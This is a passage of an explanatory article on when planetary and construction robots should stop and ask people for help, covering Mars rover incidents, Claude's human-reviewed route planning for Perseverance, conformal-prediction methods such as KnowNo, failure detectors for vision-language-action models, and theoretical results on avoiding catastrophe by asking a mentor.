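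They had two reasons to think this was safe. According to the rover's mechanical specifications, it can still free itself after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The ground was also firm on the earlier drives, so the wheels were unlikely to sink. Tracking kept failing for the first 26 metres of the third drive, then recovered when the rover reached ground with more features.

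The 20-metre distance came from experience. Curiosity's engineers based a similar check on how deep they were willing to let the wheels dig in, according to Rankin and colleagues. Opportunity had once been stuck for five weeks after its wheels turned through about 45 metres in soft ground.

An engineer could now build the same fallback into the software, to use whenever tracking fails on firm ground. But the first time, someone had to know why the stopping rule existed and see that the danger it guarded against was small on this slope. The rover's own software could not combine camera data, mechanical specifications and soil behaviour to work that out.

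Building a landing pad could cause the same trouble. The smoother the robot makes the ground, the fewer features its cameras can track. Engineers could anticipate this and place markers around the site, an option Perseverance did not have.

### Stops that needed a diagnosis

Perseverance has already had a problem like the pad builder's stone. On sols 896 and 897, steering motors stalled as wheels pushed against rocks that did not budge, and a third steering fault followed two sols later. The faults affected different motors and looked different in the data, so the engineers concluded that the terrain had caused them, rather than the rover. Together with the mission's scientists, they worked out that the first two rocks were mostly buried. They had the rover turn on the spot less often in that area and reviewed the limits on its motors.

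These stalls and later ones also showed that some of the rover's brakes were closing while their motors were still turning too fast, which can damage both. Engineers allow each motor only five such events over the mission, and by sol 1052 one steering motor had already had three. The team stopped all driving to find the cause.

Perseverance has fewer brake-control circuits than brakes, so some brakes share a circuit and have to close together. When a motor stalled, its brake could not close until the other motor on the circuit had stopped. Meanwhile, tension in the stalled motor spun it backwards, and the brake closed on a moving motor. Verma and colleagues describe how the team changed nine settings so that a gentler kind of stop would happen first. Driving resumed on sol 1066. Maimone and colleagues later traced a new series of steering faults on easy ground to a side effect of this repair,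 and the team had to adjust the settings again.

Nobody had listed either the buried rocks or the brake problem as a question with a set of possible answers. A rule could stop the rover when a motor drew too much current, but finding the cause required pictures, motor data, tests on a duplicate rover and knowledge of the wiring.

People sometimes misjudged the terrain too. Planners expected an easy climb up a hill called Summerland Trail because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before, but the soil was so loose that drive after drive ended in a fault. They then noticed rocks poking through on the northern side and guessed that the ground there would be less slippery. They got the rover there by driving sideways along the slope and backwards, and it eventually reached the top. At another site, Midtoya, the wheels slipped by more than 94 per cent and the scientists chose to go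 elsewhere.

People have been even more closely involved in work with the robotic arm. After Perseverance grinds a patch of rock, the team always studies the result before placing instruments a few centimetres above it, because nobody can predict exactly what shape the grinding will leave, and the rock occasionally cracks or shifts. But a program on Earth called Target Wizard has cut the time needed to check a possible target from hours to seconds, and the job now usually takes two planning cycles instead of three.

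People have also improvised with the arm. In February 2025, scientists wanted to examine the powder left around a drill hole, but it lay in a steep cone and the instrument needed a flat surface. The arm carried a plate about 8 centimetres wide, designed to find the exact position of a rock by touching it. Engineers realised they could flatten the cone by pressing the plate onto it. This worked, and two sols later the rover made its first observation of drill cuttings.

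Construction consists largely of this kind of contact work, so a pad builder would probably need help more often than the driving records suggest.

### Route plans from Claude

Even when nothing goes wrong, a rover needs people to tell it where to go. Planners mark out a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and AutoNav plots the rover's path between them. Claude chose the waypoints for two drives in December 2025, as part of the planning work on Earth described earlier.

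JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, analysed pictures and slope data from orbit, identified boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous path. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. It then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

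Engineers ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables and reviewed the route themselves. They made only minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed more clearly the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so the rover drivers divided that stretch of the route more finely. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

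Both drives succeeded, but AutoNav was available to steer round obstacles between the waypoints, so the drives don't show how well Claude's route would have worked without it. AutoNav can't detect sand, so the rover had the least onboard protection against planning mistakes involving it. The one correction that Anthropic describes in detail concerned sand.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route. The rover needs as much guidance as before, but a general-purpose model on Earth can now supply part of it.

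### Three rovers with one instruction

On the Moon, NASA intends to let robots do more of their own planning. Its CADRE project (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) consists of three rovers, each about the size of a carry-on suitcase, and a base station on their lander. According to Kanjumba's *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (2026), the rovers will receive a single instruction, to work out among themselves how to explore a patch of ground.

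The rovers communicate by radio. One acts as leader and divides up the work, and each then plans its own path. They map the surface with stereo cameras and look beneath it with radar, and some of the radar measurements require them to drive in formation. They have to stop regularly to cool down in the heat of the lunar day, so the software also has to schedule the work around their temperatures and batteries.

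CADRE has not flown yet, but it is due to travel on Intuitive Machines' IM-3 lunar mission. In mid-November 2026, Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive was still "laser focused" on that mission.

If the system works, people will no longer have to decide which rover does what next. Scheduling known tasks for known robots requires good planning software rather than general intelligence. The team could also keep working when one rover stops. That may be more useful for construction, because a request for help would delay one machine instead of the whole site.

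### Which requests still need reasoning

Narrow software has done best with questions that recur in the same form and have answers engineers can check. It can now find a way around a rock and work out the rover's position, both of which used to require people on Earth.

People had to reason when the question was unclear. They asked why a brake had closed too early, whether a safety limit suited the terrain, and what else a contact sensor could do. Several of their answers became settings or software, so the same problem would need less thought next time. This suggests that a robot doing repetitive construction work could become steadily more independent without human-level reasoning on board, as long as new kinds of problems keep getting rarer.

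It is hard to tell from the rovers how rare requests for human help would become, because Rankin and colleagues sort Curiosity's stops by the limit that triggered them, not by how difficult they were to resolve. Most of the error states cleared quickly, which suggests that only a small share were hard, but those could take specialists weeks or months to resolve.

The rovers could also wait, and they often had somewhere else to go. When the sand at Midtoya proved too slippery, the scientists picked other rocks to study. But the pad builder has to finish the pad it has started, so if a boulder is in the way, someone has to find a solution.

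## Can a robot tell when it needs help?

Stop-and-ask works only if something makes the robot stop before it does damage that nobody can undo. Engineers can trigger the stop in three main ways, which would play out differently at the pad builder's stone:

| Trigger | What the software checks | What might happen at the stone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Whether a measurement, such as tilt or motor current, has passed a set value | The load on the blade passes its limit, and the robot stops pushing |
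| Low confidence | How sure the planning model is of its choice | The model rates "push it" and "drive round it" about equally, so the robot asks before touching the stone |
| Separate detector | Whether the scene or the robot's behaviour is unusual, or resembles past failures | The robot keeps starting the same cut and giving up, and a second program raises an alarm |

Most of the rover stops on Mars happened because a measurement crossed a fixed limit. Fixed limits are simple and take little computation, but they cover only what somebody decided to measure, so Curiosity could damage its wheels without triggering one. They also respond to the effects of a problem, which can appear too late.

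### How Spirit got stuck

In April 2009, Spirit was driving past a low plateau called Home Plate, dragging a front wheel that had stopped working three years earlier. Project manager John Callas explains in JPL's *Spirit* (2010) that the rover had driven on this terrain successfully before. This time it broke through the surface into what he calls a "perfectly camouflaged 'tiger trap'". *Spirit Mars Rover Mission* (Arvidson and Bell, 2010) describes a thin crust of sulfate-rich soil over loose sand.

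The team tried to drive out, but the wheels mostly spun. NASA's *Spirit's Wheels Digging into Soft Ground, Sol 1899* (2009) reports that the rover moved a total of about 36 centimetres over ten sols. By then the wheels had sunk about halfway into the ground, and the team worried that the rover's belly might touch rocks, according to JPL's *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy* (2009). A middle wheel stalled on 6 May, and the team suspended driving.

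People on Earth had ordered those drives and could see how little the rover was moving, so they would have learned little from a request for help. The rover needed a warning before the crust broke, and it's hard to see what could have provided one. The ground looked ordinary, so a planning model would probably have rated the route safe, and a detector that compared the view with earlier pictures would have found nothing unusual. A program monitoring the wheels could have stopped them sooner and kept the rover from sinking so deep, but only after it had broken through. A pad builder could at least press on doubtful ground with its blade before driving onto it.

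Limits can also stop a robot too early. Spirit's first escape drive, in November 2009, stopped as soon as it began because the rover exceeded a tilt limit. JPL's *Second Planned Extrication Drive is Straight Ahead Again* (2009) reports that the team planned to repeat essentially the same drive two sols later. According to JPL's *Free Spirit* (2009), the third attempt ended after about 4 metres of commanded wheel motion, when a rear wheel turned more slowly than expected.

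Spirit never got out. It sent its last message on 22 March 2010 (Rayl, 2011, *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*). NASA sent more than 1,300 commands to try to get a reply before giving up in May 2011.

### Turning confidence into a decision

A robot that asks for help when its confidence is low can stop before it touches anything, but it needs a sensible threshold. Language models can be very confident and wrong, so engineers can't simply tell the robot to act whenever its model is 80 per cent sure.

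*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold from a record of the model's past performance. Its system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, an older statistical method that produces a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) credits KnowNo as the first system to use this method to decide when a robot needs human help.

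One of KnowNo's test instructions is to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Using single letters avoids a bias, because a long sentence tends to get a lower probability than a short one.
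3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it shows them to a person, who chooses.

To find the threshold, people first label the right answer in N example cases. Each case then gets a calibration score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little credit. The engineers choose an error allowance ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score in position

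k = ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 examples and an error allowance of 15 per cent, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so they take the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Suppose the pad builder's model gives "push the stone" 0.55, "drive round it" 0.30, "dig it out" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. Two options reach 0.2, so the robot asks for help. If the model had given "push the stone" 0.85, no other option could have reached 0.2, and the robot would have pushed.

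If a new case comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 possible places among theirs. In 341 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the right answer is in the set. The probability of this is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often.

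An unlucky choice of 400 examples could make the threshold too lax, so Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter error allowance, which makes them 99 per cent sure of reaching the target rate with the examples they have. They also adapt the method to jobs with several steps. If each of ten independent steps had an 85 per cent chance of being right, the robot would get the whole job right only about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore score each example job by the step where the model was least confident in the right answer, so that the target applies to the whole job.

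### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in two settings. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, about which the model had only partial information. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, following instructions that were often ambiguous.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
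| Chose the right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Asked for help | In 58% of steps and 92% of trials | In 67% of cases |
| Completed the task when it could not ask | 38% | 51% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate in the food test, and in both tests the robots chose the right plan at about the method's target rate. Robots using a simpler rule, which adds up the model's confidence in its best options until the total passes a set level, needed more help to choose the right plan as often. They asked for help in every food trial and in 81 per cent of the kitchen cases.

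The researchers made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, and even a very intelligent robot can't work out which snacks a stranger dislikes. The help rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a building robot would ask, though one that asked in 92 per cent of trials would be of little use on the Moon. A building robot's questions would mostly concern the ground and the equipment. They may also be harder to answer than a question about which bowl someone in the kitchen meant, because nobody on Earth knows how deep the stone goes.

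In the kitchen tests, the robot chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. The guarantee does not cover such failures. Ren and colleagues say it assumes that the robot can execute the chosen action and that the text given to the model fully describes the scene. Neither assumption is safe for a robot working in rough soil with a few cameras.

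GPT-3.5, an older model with a bias towards answers labelled D and E, was also tested on the kitchen problems, without the robot. It still met the 85 per cent target, but it had to ask for help in 86 per cent of cases. So a better model can reduce the number of requests even when it doesn't raise the success rate.

Wang and colleagues extended the method to teams of robots. If software treats a team as one robot, three robots with ten possible actions each have 1,000 joint actions to choose from. In their system, the robots instead choose in turn, each taking account of what the others have chosen. Each robot has its own set of plausible actions, so a supervisor can see which one is unsure. The team can first try choosing in a different order, and it calls a person only if that doesn't resolve the uncertainty. This led to fewer requests for help than treating the team as one robot. The guarantee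 again depends on the robots carrying out every action without error.

### What an unfamiliar site does to the guarantee

The argument about the 401 places fails if the new case comes from a different source from the 400 examples. Suppose engineers collect the examples in a test yard where nearly all the stones are loose, but the lunar site is full of buried boulders. From above, the boulders look like loose stones, so the model still gives "push the stone" 0.85. The right answer is now often "drive round it", but the model gives that only 0.10, which is below the threshold. Only "push the stone" remains, so the robot pushes without asking for help.

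The true error rate at the new site could be 15 per cent or 60 per cent, and the calculation can't show which. The number of help requests can't show it either, because a robot that is wrong but confident asks for help less often than one that is rightly unsure. Few requests may therefore mean that the robot is failing to recognise its errors.

The obvious remedy is to collect new examples at the site and have people label the right answer for each. The formula sets a minimum number of examples, because the position k can't be larger than N. An error allowance of 1 per cent requires at least 99 examples, and an allowance of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999. With fewer, the robot can't rule out any option and has to ask every time.

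Labelling examples is easy in a laboratory, where Ren and colleagues needed 1.5 to 4 hours to label 400. At the simulated lunar outpost described earlier, where an answer takes about five minutes, 99 questions would take more than eight hours of contact with Earth. On Mars, with one exchange a day, they would take over three months. The examples would also go out of date whenever the robot moved to a different kind of ground or started a new kind of work.

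### Detectors that watch the robot

KnowNo chooses between plans written in words, but many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, foundation models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. These models can fail in the middle of a movement, when there is no list of options to compare. According to *SAFE* (2025), they also succeed on only 30 to 60 per cent of new tasks, compared with 80 to 90 per cent of the tasks they were trained on.

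The model's own confidence was a poor warning sign in *SAFE*'s tests. *SAFE* measured how often a failed run got a higher alarm score than a successful one, where chance would give 50 per cent. Four methods based on the probabilities behind the model's movements averaged between 48 and 62 per cent.

A separate detector did better. The team noticed that a model's internal activity tends to enter the same region when a run is failing, even across different tasks. They trained a small network to recognise this pattern from recordings of successful and failed runs. It averaged 78 per cent on tasks it had not seen, and it adds less than a thousandth of a second to each decision. But in the real-robot tests, some of its alarms came only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. That is too late if the object cannot be replaced, such as the only spare part on the Moon.

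*SAFE* needs recordings of failures, which are expensive to collect with real construction machines. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid this by looking for two signs of trouble:

- **Unusual internal activity.** The software measures how far the model's activity is from anything that occurred with its training data.
- **Inconsistent plans.** The model plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. The overlapping parts of the two plans should roughly agree, and if they keep disagreeing, the robot is probably failing.

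The signs complement each other because inconsistent plans reveal jerky, erratic behaviour, while unusual activity better reveals a robot repeating the same useless action. Seligmann and colleagues tested the combination with two robot models on six real tasks, using a score that reaches 1 when a detector finds every failure without a false alarm. Scores ranged from 0.63 for one model arranging cups to 1.00 for the other in a toy kitchen.

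Their method can miss a robot that does the wrong thing without showing signs of trouble, for example by stopping too early or ignoring part of its instruction. They also warn that it offers no formal guarantee, so nobody should rely on it alone where people could get hurt. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes a detector that is meant to catch some problems earlier. Before the robot moves, the detector uses the first picture and the instruction to estimate how unusual the task is. It combines this estimate with data on the robot's movements and internal activity.

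*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful figures for stop-and-ask, because it counts an alarm as a success only if it comes no later than the mistake. Its detector, VLA-TuG, also reads a model's internal activity, but it trains only on the part of each failed run before the mistake. Training on the rest would teach it to recognize runs that have already failed, which is too late to prevent the failure.

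They set the alarm threshold in two ways. Ordinary conformal prediction limits false alarms among successful runs but doesn't control how many failures the detector misses. A stricter method sets targets for both and gives no threshold at all if the data can't support them. With a false-alarm target of 20 per cent, the results on simulated tasks were:

| Threshold method | Tasks | False alarms in successful runs | Failures caught in time | Failures missed or caught late |
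|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Familiar | 19.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary | New | 37.2% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Stricter | Familiar | 10.4% | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| Stricter | New | 15.5% | 37.0% | 63.0% |

The first two rows show the effect of an unfamiliar site. The false-alarm rate was almost exactly on target for familiar tasks but nearly doubled for new ones, where the detector also missed more failures.

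The stricter method kept false alarms under control on new tasks, but the detector then caught little more than a third of failures in time. It also produced a threshold in only 7 of the 14 test runs, and in none when the false-alarm target was 10 per cent. Engineers would at least learn before launch that their detector wasn't good enough, but only if they had plenty of data. In tests with a real robot arm, each run had only 12 to 14 successful examples for calibration, too few for the stricter method to work.

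Podolinsky and colleagues also had VLA-TuG predict the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object. This could save a supervisor time, but on new simulated tasks the detector's top three guesses included the right type only 56 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for random guesses. The most common failure in those simulations, at 37 per cent, was acting on the wrong object. A robot can do that smoothly and confidently, and Seligmann and colleagues expect their own detector to miss mistakes of that kind.

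### A job with a hundred steps

Small error rates matter a great deal in construction because the jobs are long. Suppose a robot has to complete 100 independent steps, fails on 4 per cent of them, and ruins the job if a failure goes uncaught. Its chance of finishing without help is

0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7%

Now add a detector that catches 95 per cent of failures in time, and suppose that help always works. Only 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2 per cent of steps now end in an uncaught failure, so the chance of finishing is

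0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

In the best case for stop-and-ask, the robot would ask people for help with only about four steps out of a hundred, and it would usually finish a task that it would almost never finish alone.

The example assumes a detector that never raises a false alarm and is much better than the one Podolinsky and colleagues measured. Their rates are for whole simulated tasks, but applying them to individual steps gives a rough idea of the difference. The last row uses a more sensitive threshold, which caught 89.8 per cent of failures on new tasks but raised false alarms in 79.2 per cent of successful runs.

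| Detector | Chance of finishing | Requests over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 0 |
| Catches 95%, no false alarms | 82% | About 4 |
| VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | 34% | About 21 |
| VLA-TuG, new tasks | 21% | About 38 |
| VLA-TuG, new tasks, more sensitive | 66% | About 80 |

Most of these requests are false alarms. On familiar tasks, about three of the 21 would concern real failures, because the robot succeeds so often that even a modest false-alarm rate produces many alarms. With the more sensitive detector, the robot finishes the job about two-thirds of the time, but it asks for help on 80 steps out of 100, which is little better than asking on all of them. The new-task figures also assume that the robot fails on only 4 per cent of steps, and it would probably fail more often on unfamiliar work. At 8 per cent, the fourth row's chance of finishing the job drops from 21 per cent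 to about 4 per cent.

Real jobs differ from this model in ways that help. Many failures are harmless. For example, a robot that drops a rail can often pick it up again. Failures also tend to cluster, for instance when the light is bad or the ground is full of boulders. For the same average failure rate, clustering leaves more jobs with no failures, although the other jobs have more of them. A supervisor who sees several alarms in a row can also stop the work and look for a common cause.

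The rate of uncaught failures is the robot's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the detector misses, so engineers can lower it by improving either the robot or the detector. To finish 99 per cent of 100-step jobs, a robot that fails on 4 per cent of steps needs a detector that catches 99.75 per cent of failures. If the detector catches only 95 per cent, the robot can fail no more than about once in 500 steps. Improving the robot looks more realistic for repetitive work on prepared ground, and it also reduces the number of requests for help.

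For the most dangerous steps, engineers can require human approval every time, however confident the robot is, as Huang and colleagues do for work on a live power unit. The robot then doesn't have to recognize that it needs help. But this only works if someone knows in advance which steps are dangerous, and Spirit broke through the crust on a drive that looked ordinary.

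## Can asking for help be proved to prevent disasters?

Failure detectors and conformal prediction both let some mistakes through, and the risk of even rare fatal errors adds up over a long job. Theorists have therefore looked for a rule for when to ask for help that keeps the total chance of disaster close to zero, however long the robot works.

In the model, the job is a long series of steps. At each step the robot observes conditions such as the slope, the soil and the load on its blade. It then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Some mistakes are permanent, so the robot can't make up for them by doing better later.

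Trial and error fails when some mistakes can't be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of a machine with two possible actions. One earns a reward at every step, and the other leads to a trap where the machine earns nothing forever. In a second possible world, the two actions swap roles. If the machine can't tell which world it is in, no method of learning does well in both. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports a simulation in which an ordinary exploration method promptly got a Mars rover stuck in a crater.

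### Answering correctly or not at all

In *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), a learner sees one case after another. Each time, it must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", after which it learns the right answer. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also be limited, because otherwise the learner could avoid every mistake by never answering.

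Their example is a bar with a group of regulars. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With 20 regulars there are more than a million possible guest lists, and a learner that simply memorizes answers may have to ask about every one. But there are only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner that keeps a list of these pairs, and asks only when the remaining pairs lead to different predictions, rules out at least one pair with each question, so it needs at most 379 questions.

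This saving depends on the bar having exactly one troublemaker and one peacemaker. If there are two troublemakers, the true explanation isn't on the learner's list, and the learner can give wrong answers without ever asking for help.

A learner that must never be wrong can also have to ask a very large number of questions. Suppose a stone is safe to push only if several conditions all hold, and engineers have 40 yes-or-no measurements that might be among them. A learner that refuses to push whenever it is unsure, and is corrected after each mistake, makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them unnecessary refusals that do no damage. Under Li and colleagues' bound, a learner that must never be wrong could need on the order of a million questions. It therefore makes more sense to limit the harm from a robot's mistakes than to forbid them all.

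### Why asking rarely can fail

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the harm into the model. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole job. The robot never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is

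mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps − robot's chance

As the number of steps T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the robot asks for help should shrink to zero.

In general, no method can guarantee that a robot avoids catastrophe while rarely asking for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the robot asks shrinks to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. This means the robot could be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when its mentor is perfectly safe.

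The proof uses a world that is hard to learn. Imagine a scale of situations from 0 to 1, cut into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, averaging 1 in 40,000. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so an answer about one section says nothing about the next. Suppose the robot makes a million decisions, about 100 in each section, and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. That makes 450,000 risky decisions, and its chance of surviving them all is

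(1 − 1/40,000)⁴⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 77,000

The robot could ask 10,000 questions instead and learn every section. But the proof can then use a world with more, narrower sections. Narrower sections make each wrong guess less risky, so the job must be longer for the risks to add up. The theorem therefore concerns very long jobs in a worst-case world. It doesn't mean that a lunar robot making a few thousand decisions is bound to fail.

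### What makes a guarantee possible

Plaut and colleagues then show that a robot can achieve both goals under two main assumptions.

The first is local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the mentor's advice is m(x) in situation x and m(x′) in situation x′, using the wrong piece of advice in x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

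L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number. A cliff edge breaks this rule if the robot describes its situation only by its position, because one step makes all the difference. It may hold if the description includes the distance to the edge.

The other assumption is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, from a family of patterns the robot is given in advance. "Push if the resistance is below some value" is one such pattern. For simple rules like this, the proof also requires some randomness in the situations, so that they don't always fall where the robot is least sure. Neither assumption is enough alone. The world with 10,000 sections satisfies local generalization but has no learnable pattern, and without local generalization a single mistake could be fatal even if the pattern is learnable.

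The robot works as follows:

1. It keeps a weighted collection of possible rules for the mentor's behaviour and uses them to choose an action.
2. It looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that same action.
3. If the nearest one is too different from the present situation, the robot asks and follows the answer.
4. Otherwise it acts. It also asks at random now and then, and gives less weight to rules that predicted the wrong answer.

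Learning limits the number of mistakes the robot makes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. If the robot makes 20 mistakes during a job and each adds at most 0.1 per cent to the risk, together they add at most 2 per cent. To keep the total small on longer jobs, the robot has to be stricter about which situations it treats as familiar.

A robot can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, so a useful guarantee must also cover how well it does its work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to reward. It compares the robot with a mentor who starts from the same place and chooses their own actions throughout. Some earlier measures judged an agent only by how well it did from wherever it had ended up, so a rover stuck at the bottom of a crater could get a perfect score if it did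 as well as possible there. Under the new measure, the rover is marked down for everything the mentor would have gone on to achieve. The robot's average reward still approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking for help still falls to zero.

These results support the idea behind stop-and-ask. In the proofs, the robot only has to recognize unfamiliar situations and learn from the mentor's answers. It can leave the rest, including diagnosing new problems, to the mentor.

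### Sixty questions or 216,000

The number of questions a robot asks depends heavily on how far it can reuse each answer. Suppose only the slope matters, slopes range from 0 to 30 degrees, and advice about one slope holds for any slope within half a degree of it. If the robot asks only when a slope is more than half a degree from every slope it has already asked about, it will ask at most 60 times. Thirty questions would be enough if they were ideally spaced, but the robot can't choose the order in which it meets slopes.

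Now suppose that soil firmness and blade load matter too, independently, and that each also has a range 60 times as wide as the distance over which advice carries over. The robot can reuse an answer only if all three features are close, so it may need

60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 questions

In the simulated lunar outpost, each answer took about five minutes. At that rate, 60 questions would take five hours, and 216,000 would take more than two years of unbroken contact. On Mars, with one exchange a day, 60 questions would take two months and 216,000 would take nearly 600 years. A robot using the actual method could ask even more often, because it reuses an earlier answer only if that answer recommended the action it is now considering.

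A robot that generalizes better needs far fewer questions:

| What the robot can rely on | Most questions it could need |
|---|---|
| Advice carries over half a degree, or the equivalent, in all three features | 216,000 |
| Advice carries over twice as far in each | 27,000 |
| One of the three features makes no difference | 3,600 |
| Only one combined measure matters, such as expected wheel slip | 60 |
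| Wheel slip is a weighted sum of the three features, and answers give it exactly | 3 |

The last row follows from Li and colleagues' result that a learner can work out an exact weighted sum of d features from d questions. With noisy answers, their bound on the number of questions grows roughly with the cube of d.

A robot that can ask for help therefore needs less general ability, but it still needs some. Either engineers or the robot must work out which features matter and which situations are alike. Engineers can do much of this in advance for a single job on known ground. A robot with many unfamiliar jobs would need to do more of it alone or ask far more questions. It must also generalize correctly. If it wrongly treats soil firmness as irrelevant, it will drive into soft ground without asking.

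The theorems have the same difficulty with many features. In the follow-up paper, the bound on the share of steps with a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features. Leaving out the constants gives a rough idea of how slowly it falls:

| Features | Share of steps after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
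| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

At one step per second, 10¹⁶ steps would take more than 300 million years. These are upper bounds, and a real robot might do much better, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

They also assume that the robot can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, show how this assumption can fail. They worked with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent can learn to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin that is usually there. Asking for help consistently improved its results when the coin was elsewhere. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked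 only after it had made a mistake. Its internal state didn't seem to represent the coin, so a level with the coin in a new place would not have registered as unfamiliar.

### Two other kinds of proof

Kosoy also proves that a learner can rely less and less on a mentor, as do Cohen and Hutter (2020) in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Both proofs need a list of possible worlds that includes the real one, but not a measure of similarity.

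In Kosoy's version, the list and the numbers of situations and actions are all finite. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least some chance of taking the best action. The learner acts alone only if, under every possibility still on its list, the advisor might take the same action, which means the action isn't a trap. Otherwise it asks the advisor to act. The learner can do better than the advisor because it learns which of the safe actions is best. The number of requests grows roughly as the fourth root of how far ahead the learner plans, so planning 10,000 times further ahead means about ten times as many requests. But a finite list suits a machine with a few known modes much better than a robot on open ground, where every stone is slightly different.

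Cohen and Hutter allow an infinite list of possible worlds, including any that a computer program could simulate. Their agent takes the most probable worlds until they cover a set share of its belief, say 95 per cent, and picks the plan whose worst outcome across those worlds is best. It hands over to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan looks worthless in the worst case. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help falls to zero.

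With enough pessimism, the agent will also probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers couldn't have described that event. The proof imagines a world exactly like the real one, except that all rewards stop once the event occurs. As long as the agent takes that world seriously, causing the event looks worthless, so it does something else or asks. If the agent starts out giving that world a probability of w and its pessimism covers a share β of its belief, the chance that the protection fails is at most

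(1 − β) / w

If w is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 99.999999 per cent. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long such an agent might keep asking, and in general nobody could compute its decisions. The protection also doesn't cover events that the mentor causes. It would not have saved Spirit, because people on Earth ordered the drives that trapped it.

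### Managing without a mentor

A robot can sometimes measure danger instead of asking about it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) tests this on maps of real Martian terrain, counting slopes above 30 degrees as unsafe. The simulated rover starts on ground that engineers know to be safe. It measures the slope there, infers that nearby ground can't be much steeper, and moves only to places it can reach and leave safely. The method provably explores all the ground the rover can safely reach, with a high probability of never exceeding the slope limit.

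Newer methods are faster. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, the method in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for a baseline method. It also identified nearly three times as many safe squares and never broke the safety limit, which the baseline did once.

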